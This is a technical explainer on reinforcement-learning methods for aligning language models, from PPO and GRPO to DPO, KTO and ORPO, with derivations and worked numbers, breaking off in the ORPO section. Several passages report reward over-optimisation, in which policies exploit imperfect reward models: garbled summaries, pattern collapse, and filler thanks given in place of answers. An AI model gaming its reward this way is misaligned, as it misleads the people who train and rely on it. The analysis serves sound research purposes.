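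The danger is that the policy finds text whose score grows faster than its penalty. This happened in two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter model. The KL divergence reached about 50 in one and 85 in the other. The penalty subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points, yet both runs finished with a higher total reward than the other runs. Their summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Someone monitoring these runs could have spotted the problem from the KL divergence, but not from the reward.

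The critic then predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. PPO compares successive predictions:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here V is the critic's prediction, r_t is the reward at token t and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in this example. Suppose the policy writes a useful fact at token 120 and the prediction rises from 1.20 to 1.45. Then δ is 0.2475, so the token gets credit 80 tokens before the score arrives. An inaccurate critic gives credit to the wrong tokens. One sign of this is a critic loss that stays high or jumps. Critic loss is the average squared gap between the predictions and the rewards that followed. A low loss does not prove that the critic is useful, because if final scores hardly vary, a critic that predicts their average at every token has a low loss but cannot distinguish good tokens from bad ones.

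Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines these differences into an advantage for each token:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight the sum gives to later terms. At λ = 0, the advantage is δ_t alone and depends heavily on the critic. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the rewards still to come minus the prediction at token t. That estimate is noisier, but errors in later predictions no longer affect it.

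Huang and colleagues used λ = 0.95, which gives a difference 14 tokens ahead a weight of about half and one 100 tokens ahead a weight of 0.6%. At the first token of a 200-token response, the final difference has a weight of about 0.00004, so the score influences that token almost entirely through the critic. In their summaries, which had at most 53 tokens, the corresponding weight was 7%. With the same λ, training therefore relies more on the critic as responses grow longer. Logs don't measure this reliance directly, and the only sign of a poorly chosen λ is usually a reward that rises too slowly.

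The last step changes the policy. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability at sampling. For each token, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

With ε at 0.2 and an original probability of 0.30, there is no further incentive to raise the probability above 0.36 when the advantage is positive, or to lower it below 0.24 when the advantage is negative. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch. On the first pass, every ratio of new to original probability should be exactly 1, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, changes the probabilities between runs and moves the ratio away from 1, so they turned it off. A mismatch between the sampling software and the training software has a similar effect.

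Clipping limits movement only relative to the policy that generated the current batch. If each of ten batches raises a token's probability by 20%, the probability grows by a factor of 6.2, so clipping does not prevent slow drift from the reference model. It is useful to log entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. A rapid fall in entropy means that the policy is settling on a few phrases and will soon stop sampling alternatives that might be better.

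### What the implementation studies found

Researchers in other areas of reinforcement learning had known for some years that PPO depends on such details. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, from Fudan University and ByteDance, cites 2020 work that traced much of PPO's apparent gain in reward to small code changes. The paper investigates which changes matter for language models.

The Fudan team began with plain PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. The training loss converged and the reward rose, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the responses correspondingly better. The problem was visible in three other metrics: KL divergence increased, responses grew longer, and perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model, so low values on the policy's own responses mean that they have become formulaic. The team called this "pattern collapse".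 The optimiser was working but the reward score was misleading, so this is mostly a case of reward over-optimisation.

They then tried remedies separately before combining the best:

| Change to plain PPO | Result in the Fudan experiments |
|---|---|
| Divide rewards by a running standard deviation | Little difference |
| Standardise rewards, then clip them | Steadier, but signs of later collapse remained |
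| Standardise advantages, then clip them | Similar, but harder to tune |
| KL penalty at every token, weight 0.05 | Stable over long runs |
| Bonus for high entropy | Could work, but changing one threshold by 10% made runs fail |
| Different clipping range for the probability ratio | Little difference |
| Train the critic before changing the policy | Steadier training |

The KL penalty mattered most. Anthropic had earlier used a weight of 0.001 and seen no significant effect, possibly because the weight was too small. Combining fixes did not always help, because some adjustments to the advantages and to the critic's loss worked against each other. The final recipe, PPO-max, uses standardised and clipped rewards, the KL penalty, a pre-trained critic and several smaller measures. It ran stably for 10,000 steps. On English prompts, annotators preferred its responses to the SFT model's by 62%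 to 5% for harmlessness and by 44% to 30% for helpfulness.

These results support the claim that developers can make PPO dependable, but the most effective repair was a penalty term in the objective rather than a change to PPO itself. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts much like early stopping. The Fudan team also acknowledged that they had aimed more for stability than for the best final performance.

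Huang and colleagues tested whether outsiders could reproduce a known success with PPO. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size and the same untuned learning rate for all of them. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written references nearly 80% of the time. PPO therefore did not need retuning for each model, although most of the settings came from OpenAI's earlier work, which had involved hyperparameter searches.

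The paper lists more than 20 details, but for PPO it reports the effect of only one, dividing rewards by their standard deviation. This made summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 chose them less often, but at equal length it made little difference. The details work as a set, but the paper doesn't show which of the others are necessary.

It is hard to say why the two runs failed. They used the same settings as the other 1-billion-parameter runs, so chance played a part. The reward model was also poor, and a better optimiser would have maximised the same inaccurate score more efficiently. At that size, the reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than chance, compared with 73% and 77% at the two larger sizes.

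The two studies differ on how to initialize the critic. Huang and colleagues copied it from the reward model, following OpenAI, and cited evidence that this reduces drift. The Fudan team found that starting from the reward model or the SFT model gave similar results, and that training the critic for a while before changing the policy helped more. This pre-training may help because the reward model's outputs are meaningless in the middle of a response. A critic copied from it may predict −5 for a response that will earn 0.65, which makes tokens near the end appear much better than expected, regardless of their content. Pre-training gives the critic time to correct these predictions before they affect the policy.

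### Score shifts that carry no preference

Some of the critic's difficulty comes from the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, identified this as a separate source of PPO's instability. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but can change PPO's updates.

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to each of two prompts, giving the worse response 1 and the better one 2. A critic early in training predicts 1.5 for both prompts, so the advantages are correct, at −0.5 and 0.5. A second reward model ranks the responses the same way but adds 10 to both scores on the second prompt. With the same critic, the advantages on that prompt become 9.5 and 10.5, and PPO makes both responses more likely.

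Standardising the advantages across the batch makes things worse. The four advantages become −1.09 and −0.90 on the first prompt and 0.90 and 1.09 on the second. PPO then makes the better response to the first prompt less likely and the worse response to the second more likely.

Wu and colleagues prove that PPO is not invariant to such shifts when the critic starts from the same point. This condition matters because a critic that had already learned to predict 11.5 for the second prompt would remove the shift. But the critic has to learn a separate offset for every prompt, including new ones, and these offsets contain no information about which response people prefer. The transformations by Wang and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues avoid the need to learn these offsets by subtracting a reference score for the same prompt. PAR's bounded reward also makes the critic's task easier.

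Pairwise PPO, or P3O, samples two responses to each prompt and uses the difference between their scores. Ignoring clipping and the probability ratios, its update follows

½ (r₁ − r₂) ∇[log π(y₁) − log π(y₂)]

where π(y) is the policy's probability for the whole response y, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the network's weights. If the first response scores 2 points more than the second, the update raises its probability relative to the second's. Adding 10 to both scores has no effect. The method needs no critic and no GAE, though it still clips large changes.

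Wu and colleagues tested P3O on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogue data, with policies of up to 6 billion parameters. On dialogue, it reached higher rewards than PPO at the same KL divergence, and GPT-4 chose its responses over PPO's 57.0% of the time. The advantage is moderate, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of invariance, because P3O also removes the critic and treats the whole response as one choice. Either change could explain the gain.

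### The case for a simpler algorithm

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, went further and questioned whether RLHF has the problems that PPO was built to solve. In games or robotics, a policy often starts with random behaviour, its updates are noisy, and a single large update can ruin it. A language model starts from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and at each step it gives most of its probability to a few sensible tokens. Destructive updates should therefore be rarer, so methods that accept some systematic error to reduce noise may do more harm than good.

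They tested this first by varying λ in PPO, using Llama-7B and the HH data. Training reward was highest at λ = 1, which reduces noise least, and fell steadily as λ decreased. They then examined clipping and found that it affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and that removing it did no harm and perhaps helped slightly. This finding applies to training that stays close to on-policy. The probability ratios can drift further when a program reuses each batch many times or samples from an older policy.

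Their third argument concerns the unit of choice. PPO treats each token as a separate action, but the reward model judges only the finished response. Appending a token to a text also has no random outcome, so the environment adds no uncertainty along the way. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore treat the whole response as a single action and use REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It changes the log-probability of a response in proportion to

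R − b

where R is the score minus the KL penalty and b is a baseline. The simplest baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses a better baseline. It samples k responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. This average estimates the expected reward for the prompt, so RLOO doesn't need a separate critic network. As with P3O, adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the update. With two responses, RLOO's update is identical to the P3O formula above.

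Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods with GPT-4 as judge, measuring win rates against the reference responses in each dataset:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B (%) | HH, Pythia-6.9B (%) | HH, Llama-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Critic kept, λ = 1, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
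| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Replacing the critic with a running average raised the win rate by only 0.3 to 3.0 points. If the critic had been making useful distinctions between tokens, removing it should have lowered the win rate. RLOO with two responses per prompt added another 3.5 to 9.7 points, which shows the value of a prompt-specific baseline, although RLOO also generates more text for each prompt. RLOO also beat DPO on all three tasks.

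The PPO figures are less trustworthy. On the HH data with Llama, PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 39 for the version without clipping and 61 for RLOO with four responses. Such short responses suggest that the run went wrong or needed tuning, and a judge would probably mark many of them down as incomplete. On summaries, Huang and colleagues got a win rate of nearly 80% from their best PPO run with the same base model. Their judge was GPT-3.5, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the result gives reason to doubt that 67.6% is PPO's limit. An ablation by Xu and colleagues, discussed in a later section, also shows that PPO gains a lot from a few well-chosen settings.

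The results are therefore stronger evidence that a simple method can work well with little tuning than that PPO is inferior. Even the first conclusion has an exception, since *Does RLHF Scale?* found methods without a critic less stable than PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues did not measure over-optimisation or collect human judgements.

### RLOO and GRPO on the same four rewards

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, also replaces the critic with a group of responses. It became widely known through DeepSeek-R1, a model trained largely on verifiable rewards. The two advantages are:

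RLOO: A_i = r_i − average of the other rewards

GRPO: A_i = (r_i − average of all rewards) / standard deviation of all rewards

Suppose four responses to a maths problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Under RLOO, each response's advantage is its reward minus the average of the other three, so the correct response has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong response has an advantage of 0 − ⅓ ≈ −0.33.

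GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard deviation of such a group as √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of correct responses. Here that is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

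Within the group, the two methods agree, since both give the correct response three times as much weight as a wrong one. Subtracting the average of all the rewards, instead of the average of the others, only changes the scale, by a factor of ¾ for four responses. Dividing by the standard deviation matters when the program adds up groups from different prompts.

### What the divisions in GRPO change

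*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. If four of eight responses succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO doubles the advantages. If only one succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.33, so GRPO triples them.

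*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the effect as giving the most weight to prompts that are almost decided and very little to contested ones. This is right about the exceptional response, which has an advantage of 2.65 in a seven-to-one split, compared with 1 for each success in an even split. But it overstates the effect on the group as a whole. The sizes of all eight advantages add up to 5.3 for the seven-to-one split and 8 for the even one. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4. The division therefore raises the lopsided group's total from 44% to 66% of the even group's, so the even group still counts for more.

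The mathematics gives another way to understand the bias. If p is the policy's success rate on a prompt, the undivided update aims to raise the average of p. Dividing by √(p(1 − p)) makes the update aim, for large groups and apart from clipping, at the average of

2 arcsin √p

because this function has a slope of 1/√(p(1 − p)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) sets out this result, which it credits to earlier work. Raising the success rate from 1% to 6% increases the function by 0.29, while going from 50% to 55% increases it by 0.10. GRPO thus treats the first improvement as about three times as valuable as the second. That could be a sensible choice for a developer who cares about very hard problems, although the formula favours very easy ones equally. In either case, a detail of the algorithm reshapes the reward.

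The effect may be worse with a learned reward model. If four responses score 2.01, 2.00, 1.99 and 2.00, the differences are probably noise. GRPO assigns them advantages of 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, the same as it would for scores of 4, 2, 0 and 2. RLOO preserves the difference in scale, so its update for the first group is 200 times smaller than for the second. The size of the gaps between scores is an imperfect measure of the reward model's confidence, but GRPO discards differences in that size between prompts altogether.

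GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length. Suppose two wrong responses have 100 and 400 tokens and the same advantage of −0.58. The penalty per token is 0.0058 for the short response and 0.0014 for the long one, so training discourages long wrong answers less strongly. Among correct responses, the division favours short ones. Liu and colleagues argue that the weaker penalty on long wrong answers may explain part of the steady growth in response length that others had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. They found the same division in several popular open-source versions of PPO, which contradicts the published formula.

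Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. They report that it prevents wrong responses from growing longer and maintains reasoning performance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that Dr. GRPO also drops the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a rule-based check stays accurate however far the policy moves. Their reason does not apply to training on preferences, because a learned reward model becomes inaccurate if the policy moves too far.

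Removing the divisions also changes the size of the loss. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* calculates that dropping the standard deviation can reduce it nearly threefold for a group of eight, while dropping the division by length can increase it a thousandfold or more. A comparison that changes only the formula may therefore test the effective step size as well as the bias.

### Credit for individual tokens

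A method without a critic gives every token in a response the same advantage. If one of the three failures in the earlier example is a 200-token solution that is correct until an arithmetic slip after token 180, RLOO assigns −0.33 to all 200 tokens, including the 180 correct ones. A well-trained critic might lower its prediction from 0.7 to 0.1 at the slip, giving that token a δ of −0.6 and leaving most of the others near zero.

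Over many samples, the good opening also appears in successful responses, so its rewards and penalties average out correctly and the uniform penalty introduces no systematic error. It does add noise, which tends to grow as responses get longer and one outcome is used to judge more choices. Groups also provide no signal when every response earns the same reward, since all the advantages are then zero. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, filters out such groups.

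Ahmadian and colleagues found no benefit from judging partial responses, but responses in their dialogue tests averaged between 16 and 104 tokens, far fewer than reasoning models write. Chan and colleagues' experiments with token-level rewards also suggest that assigning credit to individual tokens can matter at moderate lengths, since ordinary PPO became less stable as they lengthened the film reviews. A critic could help most on long responses, but those are also the hardest for it to predict, and its errors affect them most at λ = 0.95.

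Practice has moved towards the simpler methods. Yang and colleagues found in a 2026 survey that critic-free algorithms dominate research on reinforcement learning for language models, and that most methods assign credit from the final outcome. They note that some researchers still expect a critic to help on long tasks, and consider methods that assign credit through learned predictions largely unexplored. Critic-free methods also save the memory and computation that a second trained network requires, so their popularity is weak evidence that they train better models.

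Recent tests suggest that the choice of variant can matter less than other parts of the set-up. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy with two random seeds, against 52.6% for a single run of standard GRPO. The average improvement was smaller than the gap between the seeds. Changing the prompt had a much greater effect. Training more than doubled accuracy when the prompt included three worked examples, but achieved little with the question alone, where the two seeds differed by a factor of seven. Eighty steps on a small model cannot show which variant holds up over a long run, when a length bias would have time to accumulate.

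None of these changes corrects a misleading score. Wu et al. and Ahmadian et al. both left over-optimisation for future work, and Fu et al. later observed it in a Llama model they trained with GRPO.

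## View three: drop the reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop

PPO, RLOO and GRPO all search for the best policy by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by keeping the usual objective, including the KL penalty, and rearranging it into a loss that developers can compute directly from preference pairs. Several related methods drop other parts of the process, such as the reference model or the pairs.

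### The derivation

For a given prompt x, the KL-regularised objective is the average, over responses y sampled from the policy π, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π_ref is the reference model. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β = log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator on the right resembles a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to 1 over all responses. Their sum is the partition function,

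Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy π, so we only need to minimise the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

Z(x) is the sum that makes this formula impractical to compute, so DPO solves the formula for the reward instead:

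r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still present, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) between the rewards of a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, so the term β log Z(x) cancels.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 1 and 2, and β is 1. Then Z is 0.8e + 0.2e² ≈ 3.65, and the best policy gives the responses probabilities of about 0.595 and 0.405. Dividing each probability by its reference probability and taking the logarithm gives about −0.295 and 0.705. Both values are lower than the true rewards by log Z (about 1.295), so they still differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do.

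The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and adjusts it to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. For each pair,

loss = −log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the policy's implied reward in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues show that the partition term also cancels under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of more than two responses.

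The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, that the reference model gives every response some probability, and that the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes the labellers' preferences. Under these assumptions, and with unlimited data that covers every response, DPO and RLHF have the same best policy. A real dataset contains a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the loss directly measures only those, so the two methods can reach different policies from the same labels.

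### One pair, worked through

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3, relative to the reference model. The preferred response is now 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected one is a twentieth as probable. Their implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. This margin implies a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.622 that people would choose the preferred response, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693.

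The update moves the policy's weights in the direction

β σ(−margin) × [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) weights the pair. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.378 in the example. With a margin of −0.5 it would be 0.622, so training concentrates on pairs that the implied reward ranks in the wrong order.

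The same bracket appears in the updates of P3O and of RLOO with two responses. Those methods use responses the policy has just generated and multiply the bracket by half the difference between the two rewards. DPO uses responses already in the dataset and multiplies the bracket by a weight computed from the probabilities of the policy and the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weight. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing this loss by making rejected responses ever less likely. On summarisation, the resulting model wrote little except the word "when", over and over. A supervised-style loss can therefore ruin a model without any reinforcement learning. DPO avoids this particular failure because its weight falls to 0.007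 once the margin reaches 5, so a pair that the policy already fits well has almost no further effect.

### What DPO removes and what developers must still choose

DPO needs no reward model, no critic and no sampling during training. It uses only the policy and a reference model, and updates only the policy. Developers no longer have to choose PPO's clipping range, the λ in its advantage estimates, the number of passes over each batch of samples or a score for unfinished responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with reducing complexity and improving stability. Removing these parts does make the method less complex, but the claim about stability needs evidence from training runs.

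Developers must still set β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. With β at 0.5, the pair above has a margin of 2.5, a loss of 0.079 and a weight of 0.076, so the same change in probabilities leaves little loss to reduce. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as it does in RLHF. But DPO applies this restraint only through the pairs in the dataset. Because it takes no samples from the policy, it does not measure how far the policy's own responses have moved from the reference model's.

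Training also requires choosing a learning rate. In the original experiments, the default rate rose gradually to one millionth over the first 150 steps, and each batch contained 64 pairs.

Ideally, the reference model is the SFT model that generated the responses. The HH dialogues came from an unknown model, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on the preferred responses and used the result as the reference. This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data but cannot remove it completely.

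The dataset matters more in standard DPO than in RLHF because it supplies all the responses that the policy learns from. In RLHF, a reward model can score new responses to prompts that nobody has labelled, as it did in the last stage of InstructGPT's training. Standard DPO cannot use such prompts until someone collects and labels responses to them.

### Does the derivation explain PPO's instability?

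Rafailov and colleagues use the same algebra to explain why PPO can be unstable. Minimising the divergence between the policy and π* is equivalent to maximising the average of

r(x, y) − β log Z(x) − β log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The middle term is the baseline, which depends only on the prompt and keeps the updates from becoming too noisy. PPO normally estimates it with its critic. Some earlier work instead subtracted the reward of a human-written response, which amounts to estimating the term from a single sample. DPO needs no baseline because its implied reward already has the term subtracted.

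Suppose the two responses to the easy prompt, which score 9 and 10, are equally likely under the reference model, β is 0.1 and training has just begun. Without a baseline, the algorithm multiplies its updates by 9 or 10, and the average square of these multipliers, a rough measure of noise, is 90.5. Subtracting the baseline β log Z(x), which is 9.93, leaves multipliers of −0.93 and 0.07, with an average square of 0.44.

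Subtracting the ordinary average score, 9.5, works even better in this case, because the multipliers become −0.5 and 0.5, with an average square of 0.25. RLOO and GRPO estimate the average score without a critic or Z(x). The argument is therefore more a criticism of a missing or poorly trained baseline than of reinforcement learning itself. It is also theoretical, since Rafailov and colleagues did not measure the noise in PPO's updates.

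DPO has another advantage that the argument leaves out. Even with a perfect baseline, reinforcement learning estimates its update from randomly sampled responses, and the distribution of those responses shifts as the policy changes. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the only randomness in its data is which pairs enter each batch. However, the responses in those pairs may become less and less like what the policy generates as training continues.

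In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) helped separate these causes by running a version of PPO on fixed data, with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. This removed both the learned reward model and the sampling. Training was more stable than in ordinary RLHF but still somewhat unstable and sensitive to its settings, so part of the difficulty seems to come from PPO's own loss or its implementation.

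This simple method performed as well as DPO on six of seven models and clearly worse on the largest, a Llama model with 30 billion parameters. The six ties are weaker evidence than they appear, because none of the preference methods improved much on supervised fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters, which left little room for the methods to differ.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on models of at most 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled experiment, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews from openings of two to eight tokens, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs. They could then measure the true reward and the KL divergence of every policy.

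The sweep contained 22 training runs across all methods, with four target divergences for PPO and four values of β for DPO. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's true reward, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain that gap. Since both methods optimise the same objective, PPO must have failed to reach the best policy available. Rafailov and colleagues had normalised PPO's rewards and tuned its settings, but the sweep included only a few runs per method.

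They then trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's fell much less. The researchers had hardly tuned β, so DPO might have done better still.

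A second test compared three sets of summaries directly with those that PPO produced at temperature 0. The figures are the percentages of comparisons that each set won:

| Judge | DPO, temperature 0.25 | SFT model, temperature 0.25 | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58 | 43 | 17 |
| GPT-4, with instructions to favour concise summaries | 54 | 32 | 12 |
| GPT-4, with simpler instructions | 47 | 27 | 13 |

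DPO's lead over PPO was small. Human raters preferred DPO in 58% of 272 responses, with a margin of error of about six points if the responses were independent. GPT-4 favoured DPO under one set of instructions and PPO under the other. Rafailov and colleagues preferred the instructions that asked for concise summaries because, under the simpler ones, GPT-4 rated long, repetitive summaries more highly than people did.

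The SFT column also suggests that the PPO baseline was weak. People preferred the SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, so reinforcement learning had improved only modestly on its starting point. Huang and colleagues' later success with PPO on the same task is further evidence of a weak baseline.

Neither policy had trained on news articles. When tested on them, again at temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons and PPO's did in 26%. This was early evidence that DPO's policies could generalise to new kinds of text, even without the additional unlabelled Reddit prompts that PPO had used.

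In the dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on the HH data and compared it with a public PPO model, but they could not find a prompt or temperature at which the public model outperformed the Pythia-2.8B base model. The experiment therefore did not directly test DPO against well-run PPO. As a rough substitute, they used best-of-n sampling from a fine-tuned model, with 128 responses to each prompt. DPO did about as well or better, with far less computation per answer. The public model's failure shows how easily a PPO run could go wrong in 2023, but it is little evidence of what PPO could achieve with careful tuning, which later comparisons tested.

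### Ranking losses from the same year

At about the same time, two other teams replaced PPO with losses that raise the probability of better responses above that of worse ones. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, start with several responses to each prompt and compute each response's average log-probability per token, p. The loss is

loss = Σ max(0, p_worse − p_better) − log π(best response)

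where the sum covers every pair of responses to the prompt. If the worse response averages −1.2 per token and the better one −1.5, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss. A pair in the right order adds nothing. The last term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best response. RRHF removes the critic, the reference model and the sampling during training. It can use human rankings, but in the main experiments a reward model ranked the responses beforehand, so the method removed the reinforcement-learning loop without removing the learned reward.

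In human comparisons on the HH data, RRHF won 27%, PPO won 25% and the rest were ties. Yuan and colleagues also tried sampling from the policy as it trained. The average reward rose from about −1.0 to 0.34, but the policy had learned to produce friendly thanks and offers of help instead of answers. Adding a KL penalty largely corrected this but required the reference model again. The basic version apparently did not need the penalty because it trained only on responses collected in advance, which limited how far it could exploit the reward model.

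Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use a loss with a fixed margin δ:

loss = max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_target|x)

Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so the first term reaches zero once the preferred response is 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. The second term, with weight λ, is supervised fine-tuning on a target response. It keeps the policy near the SFT model without a second copy in memory. The simplest version trains directly on human preference pairs and needs no reward model, critic, reference model or sampling. Its loss fell as expected, but its summaries of Reddit posts kept getting longer throughout training. They used a separate ranking model to choose a checkpoint, whose summaries averaged 41 words, compared with 27 for the human-written ones.

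A second version converged reliably. The SFT model first wrote eight summaries of each post, and an 11-billion-parameter model ranked them before training began. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the direct version struggled because other models had written the summaries in the human dataset. If so, training was steadier with summaries from the SFT model, where the policy starts, even though they required a learned ranking model. The ranking happens outside the training loop, so the model weights still take up only a quarter of the memory they need in PPO.

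Human raters preferred the second version, whose policy had 770 million parameters, to OpenAI's earlier 6-billion-parameter PPO model 66% of the time. The comparison is not entirely fair to PPO, because the ranking model was larger than the PPO model's reward model. When a reward model ordered the summaries instead, the figure was 56%, which was not statistically significant. SLiC-HF's summaries were also slightly longer, and at equal length the two systems were about equally good. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that training is more stable without a critic, because it is hard to judge a summary from its first few words.

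### KTO: labels without pairs

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, while many products collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) for such data. The name refers to the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. For a response whose log-probability ratio to the reference model is ρ,

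loss = 1 − σ(β(ρ − z₀)) if the label is good

loss = 1 − σ(β(z₀ − ρ)) if the label is bad

The reference point z₀ is a rough estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The program computes it by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, which avoids sampling from the policy. With β at 0.1 and z₀ at 1, a good response with a log-ratio of +2 has a loss of 0.475, and a bad one with a log-ratio of −3 has a loss of 0.401. Developers can weight good and bad examples differently when one kind is much rarer. KTO removes the preference pairs, the reward model and the critic, but keeps the reference model.

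KTO also handles difficult examples differently from DPO. A DPO pair with a margin of −5 has a weight of 0.993, close to the maximum, while a good response equally far on the wrong side of KTO's reference point has a weight of only 0.007. The low weight protects training from wrong labels, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore correctly labelled examples that are hard to learn.

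*Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024) reports that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. The SFT version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 53.5% on the GSM8K maths problems after training with KTO and 40.0% after training with DPO. KTO still reached 50.0% when trained on only one response from each pair. It does need tuning, because performance depended more on the learning rate than on any other setting, and the best rate was usually two to ten times DPO's. *MR-Align* (2025) adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

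### ORPO and SimPO: no reference model

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. They had found that fine-tuning on preferred responses alone also made the rejected ones more probable, since both are in a similar style. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) therefore adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

loss = SFT loss on y_w − λ log σ(log [odds(y_w) / odds(y_l)])

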